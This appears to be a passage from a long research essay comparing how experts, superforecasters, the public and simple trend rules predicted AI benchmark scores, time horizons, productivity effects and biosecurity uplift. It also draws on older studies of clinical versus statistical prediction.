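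Todd concludes that experts underestimated progress, and that superforecasters and the public underestimated it more. Murphy and colleagues had already found that where experts and superforecasters disagreed, the experts usually expected more progress. The gap between the groups was small compared with the disagreement within them. In the programming survey, for example, a quarter of the superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030, while the median expert predicted 33%.

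Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel's experts raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, and its superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)). The gap between the two groups shrank by about half. The public's average hardly changed, rising from 7.18 to 7.25.

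### Sixty percent by 2040

The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important open questions in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 60% chance, while a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

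AI took little more than a year. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines in a language that computers can check (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs had accepted it.

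The event happened, so the 60% forecast earned a respectable Brier score of 0.16. That score does not account for when the event happened, which was the surprising part. The experts answered in August and September 2025. If the median expert thought the chance was the same every year, a 60% chance by 2040 implies only about a 7% chance by late November 2026. Todd, whose other forecasts were mostly higher than the panel's, gave 7% for December 2027.

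Specialists had been even further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. The comparison doesn't show that the broader panel had better judgment, because the researchers answered eight months earlier and the panel's question was easier, since it also counted substantial help from AI.

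Some forecasts still put dates too far in the future even after AI had begun solving famous problems. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

### When superforecasters expected more than experts

Superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts did on one benchmark, ForecastBench. This benchmark, another Forecasting Research Institute project, compares language models' predictions of real events with predictions that superforecasters made in 2024. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat this human standard by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033.

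Extending a simple trend gave an earlier date for models to match superforecasters. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters, and models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate they would close the gap in 15 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the date at late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

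In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters, meaning that their scores were statistically indistinguishable. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best human forecasters, now agrees that they are close. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. It reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, but describes the sample as small.

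The panel's question remains open because AI has drawn level but has not yet pulled ahead. If it pulls ahead by 2028, the superforecasters' predictions will have been closer than the experts'. That result would still fit the idea that knowing a subject helps, because superforecasters are the people with relevant experience on a question about forecasting.

### Knowledge or optimism?

Experts' forecasts were somewhat more accurate than superforecasters' on most questions about AI. Experts may have understood the field better, or they may just have expected faster progress everywhere, which would also have made them more accurate because nearly all the outcomes were higher than people expected.

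The 2022 tournament offers a way to check, because it also asked about climate technology, which progressed more slowly than expected:

| Quantity in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, millions of tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

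Here too the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, and this time it made them less accurate. If experts tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, they will beat superforecasters only when the technology advances quickly. This would also explain why the two groups tied over all 38 questions even though the experts did better on AI.

Some forecasters have also been too optimistic about AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI automating its own research within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable quantities in their own scenario had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies also tended to be slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months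 usually took six to 18 months.

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 made lower forecasts on FrontierMath, for example, than those who expected them sooner, but their overall accuracy on the benchmarks was at least as good. This is some evidence that accuracy didn't depend only on optimism about AI progress. The respondents had chosen to take part in a survey aimed at people who follow AI closely, so their success doesn't show how well an ordinary group of AI researchers would have done.

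To distinguish knowledge from optimism, forecasters need to be tested on questions where AI progress turns out slow as well as questions where it turns out fast. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel already asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions. Scoring their forecasts on the AI benchmarks alone, alongside the no-change rule and a fitted trend, would provide the comparison missing from the 2022 tournament's published results.

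## What trend lines and scaling laws predict, and where they fail

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat trend extrapolation. Extrapolating a benchmark's trend requires several judgment calls, so two careful people can make very different forecasts.

### Drawing a line through benchmark scores

A benchmark score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, but a straight line has no such limits. Forecasters therefore often convert scores to a scale without limits, using the *logit*:

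logit(s) = ln(s ÷ (1 − s))

Here s is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6, so going from 90% to 99% counts as slightly more progress than going from 50% to 90%. The forecaster plots the logits against either the date or the logarithm of the computing power used in training, fits a straight line and extends it. The formula s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns a logit of x back into a score.

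Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 20% at the end of 2023, 50% at the end of 2024 and 80% at the end of 2025. The logits of these scores are −1.39, 0 and 1.39. A straight line through them reaches 2.77 at the end of 2026, which converts back to 94%. A straight line through the raw scores reaches 110%, which is impossible.

The two methods also differ when scores are low. If a benchmark's first two yearly scores are 10% and 20%, a line through the raw scores gives 30%, 40% and 50% for the next three years, while the logit line gives 36%, 56% and 74%. The logit line assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, but real scores may not.

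### Why training loss is easier to predict than a test score

The most regular trends in machine learning concern *training loss*, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. It is the same log loss that Carlini's quiz used, averaged over a huge number of *tokens* (words or parts of words). *Scaling laws* relate this loss to the size of the model and the amount of training text. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use a version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

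L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N is the model's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training tokens, because the next word is not always predictable. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from completed training runs.

Suppose E is 1.7, the other two terms are 0.2 each, and both exponents are 0.3. The loss is then 2.1. Multiplying N and D each by ten halves both terms, which lowers the loss to 1.9, and doing so again lowers it to 1.8. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so each tenfold increase in N and D requires 100 times as much computation.

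Loss changes smoothly partly because it gives partial credit. If a model raises the probability of the right word from 10% to 20%, its loss falls even if it would still choose another word. Most task scores count only complete, correct answers. If a model must get all ten steps of a problem right, and its chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and then 99%, its chance of solving the problem rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. Someone who saw only the final scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

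In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear abruptly as models grow, could be a sudden jump under one grading rule and a smooth rise under another. In 2024 Schaeffer and a larger group described a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests, where the result also depends on the probability the model assigns to the wrong options. If the right option's probability rises from 30% to 40% while a wrong option's rises from 20% to 45%, the model has become better at predicting the right answer but now gets the question wrong.

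Combining benchmarks removes some of this noise. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found in 2024 that a single number, a weighted combination of a model's benchmark scores, explained about 80% of the variation in scores between models. A forecaster can predict this number for a future model and then convert it into a score on a particular benchmark. But the method needs test results from a new family of models before it can predict how larger models in that family will score. Later researchers have looked for inputs that are available sooner, and Pimpale and colleagues chose the release date.

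### Forecasts published a year ahead

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods. Each starts from either training compute or release date. Some go straight to the benchmark score, while others first predict a measure of general ability, either Ruan's kind of combined score or a rating based on public votes about which of two models gave the better answer. To test the methods, they fitted each one to older models and predicted the scores of the best newer ones. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points:

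| Intermediate step | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Public rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The test used only 38 models and covered some periods as short as two months, so it provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, which uses release date to predict a model's public rating and that rating to predict its benchmark score, because ratings were available for almost all leading models.

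They published their forecasts for January 2026 in February 2025. The AI Digest survey had asked people about the same three benchmarks a little earlier, so the line can be compared with human forecasts:

| Benchmark | No change | Trend line | Survey median | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

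The trend line was more accurate than the no-change rule on all three. It was also slightly more accurate than the survey median on the first two, with errors of 6 and 16 points compared with 7 and 20. On RE-Bench, the survey median was almost exactly right, while the trend line was far too low.

The RE-Bench comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the trend line. Pimpale and colleagues had results for only eight models, and METR had made little effort to get the best performance out of them. Epoch AI notes that the final result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues' central estimate for when models would match the human experts' score of 1 was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached that score within the interval, but this is weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy because the interval spans almost eight years.

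### METR's time horizon as a forecast

AI forecasters often extend the trend in METR's *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

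In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, used this trend to predict the year's progress. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest horizon, about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave a 60% chance that the horizon would be between 15 and 40 hours.

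Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. A seven-month doubling time would have taken the record from five hours to about 6.4 in the two and a half months between the models. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so this one result doesn't refute the old trend. But Opus 4.6 had also solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. In March, Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

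Cotra's original forecast may never be checked precisely, because METR's tasks were already nearly too easy in March. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Choices hidden in a simple line

Anyone extending the time-horizon trend has to decide how far back to look. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Starting from a time horizon of five hours in late November 2025, these rates give 19, 22 and 39 hours by the end of 2026, a range almost as wide as Cotra's.

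A ceiling below 100% also changes the forecast, especially near the top of the scale. If 10% of the questions in the invented benchmark above were faulty, a curve that levels off at 90% would forecast 88% for 2026 instead of 94%. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that scores on SWE-bench Verified could reach 100%, although Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's questions are flawed. A lower ceiling would have brought their forecast of 87% closer to the result. For RE-Bench, they assumed a ceiling of 1.67, while Epoch AI calculated 1.82, but this makes little difference when scores are well below both. If the logit of a score of 0.61 increases by 1, the score rises to 1.02 with the lower ceiling and 1.05 with the higher one.

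The choice of data can matter even more. For SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues' method gave a forecast of 87% with the best published results included and 54% with only results from their own simple setup for running the models.

The shape of a trend can depend on the unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models improved steadily, their horizons would grow quickly up to 30 minutes and more slowly after that, so a line fitted to the early growth would overpredict the later growth.

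Measuring the human times differently seems to affect the trend less. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes people, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could still make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The stable doubling time matters more for forecasting METR's own numbers, but the length of the horizon matters just as much for deciding whether a model can do a week's work.

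That trend also covers a particular kind of work. AI abilities vary greatly between types of task, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined tasks such as self-driving and using a computer. METR (2026) later noted that all of the measure's original tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects lasting months require collaboration. Forecasters who extend the line to such projects are guessing that it still applies. They may have to switch to newer benchmarks, however, because leading ones often reach their limit within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

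### When the line breaks

*TasteVal* reports a clear break in a trend. Its *compute multiplier* measures how efficiently a model chooses experiments. If the best human expert needs 40 hours of processor time to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Over nine months, it would grow about 1.6 times at the old rate and 8 times at the new one.

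To find the break in the trend, the researchers tried each model's release date in turn, fitting one line before it and another after, and compared each pair with a single line. The best fit put the break at the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025. If the trend had been constant, a break this clear would appear by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The exact date is less certain, because it gave the best fit in only 48% of random resamples of the data.

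This test could not have found the break in December, because it requires at least three models on each side. GPT-5.4 came out after GPT-5.2 but scored lower (0.21 compared with 0.28), so someone checking the trend at that point could reasonably have treated GPT-5.2 as a lucky outlier.

Predicting general ability first, as Pimpale and colleagues did, would not have solved the problem. Before the break, the compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. After the break, it doubled with every 4.6 points. Together with the doubling times, these figures imply that the index rose by about 14 points in nine months after the break. A forecaster who predicted that rise exactly but used the old relationship would have expected the multiplier to grow by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 8.

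Progress on the same runs looks much steadier when measured by the *performance multiplier*, which compares the model's final score with the best expert's, regardless of how quickly the model got there. This multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant break (p = 0.12). The two measures can differ because scores tend to level off during a run, so a model that ends slightly above the expert may have reached the expert's score much earlier. Opus 5.5's final results were only 14% better than the experts', but its compute multiplier was 2.3. So whether progress sped up in December depends partly on whether the forecaster cares about the final result or the computing time it takes.

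There are signs of a wider acceleration at about the same time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

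### Can experts see a break coming?

A trend line reflects only what has already affected the scores. Experts may know that companies have begun using a new training method, or that many teams are about to start working on a particular benchmark. This is the best argument for consulting them even when a trend rule has a strong record. In December 2025, for example, anyone with good reason to expect faster progress could easily have made a more accurate forecast than *TasteVal*'s old trend line.

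Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method ignored a recent change, in which models such as OpenAI's o1 spend more computing power on reasoning before they answer. Two of the three forecasts were too low, but the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Their warning can't be scored as a forecast because they didn't say how much to add.

Other expected changes came later than predicted. ryan_greenblatt had seen "reasonably compelling" arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, might bring eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, as those arguments predicted, but no such jump had occurred by then. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later.

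Detailed knowledge of a benchmark can also mislead forecasters. In May 2025, the forecaster who wrote Epoch AI's survey analysis expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and considered even 75% reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve most of the graduate problems might score close to 75%. The result was 40.7%. He later concluded that these levels didn't separate the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't, and that he had read too much into o3's sudden jump.

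The AI Digest respondents' explanations for their RE-Bench forecasts show a similar pattern. Those who forecast 1.2 or more tended to argue that the tasks suited the new reasoning models and that companies would work hard on them. Those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement, and the result of 1.13 fell in their range. The evidence is weak because there are so few explanations, but it suggests that the survey succeeded on RE-Bench at least as much because respondents extended trends as because they anticipated a change.

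These cases don't show how often experts improve on a trend line, because people choose which of their forecasts to write about. To measure this, experts would have to record both the trend line's forecast and their own on many questions. Cotra did this for one question, and her adjustment from just under 20 hours to 24 was probably in the right direction but far too small.

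## Forecasting what AI will do for the people who use it

A benchmark score depends mainly on the model, but whether a model helps someone also depends on what that person already knows, which tasks they hand over, how much checking the work needs and how good the result has to be. Two forecasters can therefore agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether a programmer will finish sooner with it. Forecasters also usually have no trend line to start from, because trials are slow and expensive, and each one uses different people, tasks and tools.

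### A trial with 16 programmers

METR ran a trial of this kind in early 2025 and collected forecasts of the result (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 programmers had an average of five years' experience on their open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took about two hours on average.

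The trial measured the change in working time:

Change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative number means that AI saved time. The result was +19%, so the programmers took longer when they could use AI.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | −39% | 58 |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 57 |
| The 16 programmers, beforehand | −24% | 43 |
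| The 16 programmers, looking back | −20% | 39 |
| No effect | 0% | 19 |

The experts' average error was three times that of a rule predicting no effect. None of the 54 machine-learning experts forecast a slowdown, and the most cautious forecast no effect, so none did better than the rule. The measurement is imprecise because it covers only 16 programmers, with a 95% interval from a 2% to a 39% increase in working time. But the rule is closer than the experts' average forecast of −38% to every value in that range. The average forecast would have been closer only if AI had cut working time by more than 19%.

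The experts knew the trial's design, the projects and how many of the programmers had used AI tools before. Most could also earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast, minus a penalty that grew with the square of their error. Under that formula, someone who predicted a 38% saving earned about $20, and someone who predicted no effect would have earned about $49.

The trial collected no forecasts from the public, so it can't show whether experts did better than novices. The economists are the closest to a comparison group. Most of them presumably knew less about AI than the machine-learning experts, although they knew more about productivity. The two groups' average forecasts were almost identical.

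### Why the forecasts were too optimistic

Two earlier experiments had found that AI cut the time for coding tasks by 21% and 56%. The average of those figures is 38.5%, almost exactly what both groups of experts forecast, so a rule that repeated the average of past studies would have done as badly as the experts. The match may be a coincidence, but the experts may also have assumed that the trial would repeat the earlier results. If so, their mistake was to apply results from artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server from scratch, to a very different setting.

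Becker and colleagues suggest several reasons why AI helped less in their trial. The programmers knew their projects so well that they needed little help, and much of what they knew was not written where the AI could read it. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. These explanations are tentative because the trial was too small to test them separately.

The programmers were much better at comparing tasks than at judging AI's overall effect. Their time estimates correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time, and it slowed them down most where they expected it to save the least. The expert in the worked example at the start also judged the order better than the level.

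Taking part in the trial hardly corrected the programmers' estimates. After finishing their tasks, they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. People who never measure how long a task would have taken without AI get no feedback on whether it saves them time, however many hours they spend using it.

### What later studies found

The 2025 result is no longer a good guide to how AI affects programmers. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and another 47 programmers took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). For the original ten, the experts' forecast of 38% less time, which was badly wrong for early 2025, would have missed by 20 points, and a forecast of no effect would have missed by 18.

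The true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Others refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Trials like this become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, which also makes forecasts about them harder to settle.

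Researchers have since turned to records of what programmers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of finished code changes per engineer within 12 months. Output had nearly doubled in April 2026, the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, but each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes. The goal was in effect a forecast, and it proved about right, but employees could work toward it. He, Agarwal and colleagues also consider the company an unusually favorable case, and developers chose when to adopt AI.

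A forecast of AI's effect on output can be far too low by one measure and far too high by another. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and found that AI tools, including autonomous agents, raised coding activity by a cumulative 180%. The developers started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

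They attribute the gap to steps that still depend on people. If writing code is a third of the work of releasing a program and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, a 100-hour project still takes about 79 hours, so a team can release only 27% more programs in the same time.

Estimates for the AI companies are higher but less certain. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes from this that coding agents have more than doubled the company's researchers' output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

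People's own estimates have also risen. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median answers put the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI, depending on the wording. On one version of the question, they said 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the overestimates in the 2025 trial. Repeating the survey in 2027 would show whether the forecast matches later self-reports, but not whether either is accurate.

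### Too low on ability, too high on help

Biosecurity researchers have collected forecasts of both what a model can do and how much it helps people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a specialist test. The median respondent said after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, but OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

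Neither general forecasting skill nor knowledge of biology prevented this error. The experts may not have been familiar with how fast language models improve. Predicting no change would have failed too, and the published results include no trend line or forecasts from the public. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also underestimated AI companies' 2025 revenue and the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological risk.

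The error in timing mattered for the experts' estimates of danger. Their median forecast was a 0.3% annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic, rising to 1.5% if a model reached the virologists' level. A model soon did, so their forecasts implied a risk five times as high as the first figure. But people don't always revise their forecasts as they said they would when the condition comes true. A later survey, with different participants and a slightly different definition of an epidemic, again produced a median of 0.3%.

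That later survey also covered a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts with the results for 153 participants. All the participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use language models available in mid-2025. The table shows median forecasts of the share who would complete all the main tasks:

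| Forecaster | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups of forecasters. All three groups expected language models to help, but the trial found no significant difference. Only about five people succeeded in one arm of the trial and four in the other, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

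The superforecasters came closest, though with so few forecasters the differences between groups could be due to chance. They did better largely because they recognized how rarely beginners succeed at all. They were hardly better than the virologists at predicting the effect of AI itself. The superforecasters' median forecast of success was 8 percentage points higher with AI than without it, and the virologists' was 10 points higher. In relative terms, the superforecasters expected success to double, while the virologists expected it to rise by only a third.

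In biology, experts expected models to take years longer to pass a test than they did, but also expected models to help people more than they did, so experts are not simply pessimistic about AI. Raising every forecast to allow for faster progress would have improved their predictions about the test but worsened their predictions about how much models help. Experts could underestimate a model and still overestimate its help if they greatly overestimated how much of its ability reaches the user. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because different people answered the two surveys. Forecasting "no effect" is not safe in general either, since it would have been badly wrong for the earlier coding experiments and for developers' output in 2026.

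### Twelve researchers forecast an AI agent's work

The effect of an AI agent that does a whole project alone is somewhat easier to forecast, because nobody has to learn to use it well. The outcome still depends on what counts as good work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and separate computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

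Beforehand, 12 of the study's coauthors, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, estimated the chance that the agent would earn at least a "weak accept". Two said 10% or less, five said 20% to 30%, four said 40% to 60% and one said 95%. The agent's papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The median forecast of 30% had a Brier score of 0.09, and the 95% forecast had a score of 0.90.

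The coauthors also gave a median 60% chance of a more modest success, such as a defensible new answer or a result that impressed the reviewer. This forecast is harder to score because the original authors found a few minor results interesting, but the agent did not really answer either question.

On how the agent would fail, the forecasts were mixed:

| Possible problem | Coauthors who expected it | What happened |
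|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 | Yes, including experiments that were too small |
| Errors the agent could not resolve | 9 of 11 | Almost none |
| Obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 | Yes, both papers were too long |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 | No significant cases |
| A catastrophic action | 2 of 11 | No |

The coauthors were much too pessimistic about engineering. The agent fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical problem it couldn't solve was a bug in the software that ran it. Seven of the 12 correctly expected that if the agent failed, the main cause would be a lack of creativity or judgment. The agent dropped its best ideas after small tests and responded to criticism by adding caveats. A rerun of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

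The people who made these forecasts also helped interpret the outcome, and one of them, David Africa, graded one of the papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the coauthors still disagree about whether the agent lacked creativity or had locked itself into an early conclusion, so whether the forecasts matched the result on this point depends partly on how the failure is labeled. The survey included no novices. There were only two papers, and both were rejected, so always predicting rejection would have beaten every coauthor who gave the agent any chance.

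## How experts, novices and formulas compare in other sciences

Most studies of predictions about AI leave out either novices or a simple rule, and many leave out both. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have made fuller comparisons, sometimes with hundreds of people forecasting the same outcomes. Their results show how much experience helped in those fields, though they don't measure how well anyone predicts AI.

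### Clinicians against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the judgment of professionals, such as psychologists and parole officers, with formulas fitted to past cases as ways of turning information about a person into a prediction. He found about 20 studies that had tried both on outcomes such as college grades and parole violations. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better. For example, college counselors in one study interviewed students and read their files, but predicted their grades no better than a formula that used only high-school rank and one aptitude test.

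Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) later pooled 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 of them, professionals were clearly more accurate in eight, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 65. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, and their advantage did not depend on how experienced the professionals were. Few of these studies included novices. In one that did, a 1959 experiment by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, psychologists and secretaries judged from patients' drawings whether the patients had brain damage. Both groups were right about two-thirds of the time.

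Formulas have an advantage partly because they give the same answer whenever they get the same facts, and people often don't. In 1970 Goldberg fitted a formula to each of 29 clinicians' diagnoses, and the formula was usually more accurate than the clinician it was fitted to. It used no information that the clinician didn't have, so the gain must have come from removing the clinician's inconsistency.

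The psychologist Robert Holt objected that many of these contests were unfair because clinicians had to predict outcomes they don't normally predict, such as grades, while the formula had been fitted to those same outcomes. His objection is a good reason to doubt that the studies measured the best clinicians could do with practice, but it doesn't help a clinician who has to choose between intuition and an existing formula. A more serious limit is that a formula needs many past cases with known outcomes and uses only the facts its designers included. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the movies tonight, which anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule. Meehl accepted such exceptions but thought that people see them far more often than they occur.

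### Political experts, amateurs and simple extrapolation

Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock spent almost two decades collecting forecasts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 experts made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics, and gave more than 80,000 probability estimates. A typical question had three possible answers, for example that a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same.

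The experts did about as well as specialists on questions outside their own fields, where they were only informed amateurs. Undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did much worse than either group. Knowledge therefore helped, but only up to roughly the level of someone who reads a serious newspaper.

The specialists were also less accurate than rules that extended each country's recent trend, and the gap was larger with formal statistical models. Much of the problem was overconfidence. Outcomes that experts called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and outcomes they called certain failed to happen about a quarter of the time. Experts whom journalists often consulted were, if anything, more overconfident than the rest.

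The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out that Tetlock deliberately left out questions that specialists would find easy. Novices might have got many of those wrong, so the tie between specialists and amateurs applies only to hard questions. The amateurs were also highly educated professionals who followed world affairs. A closer parallel in AI would be the economists and policy specialists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose forecasts differed little from the computer scientists'.

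### Forecasting how fast people will type

Political events can't be rerun, so a wrong forecast may just be bad luck. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked people to forecast how 15 versions of one large experiment would turn out, a task closer to machine-learning research.

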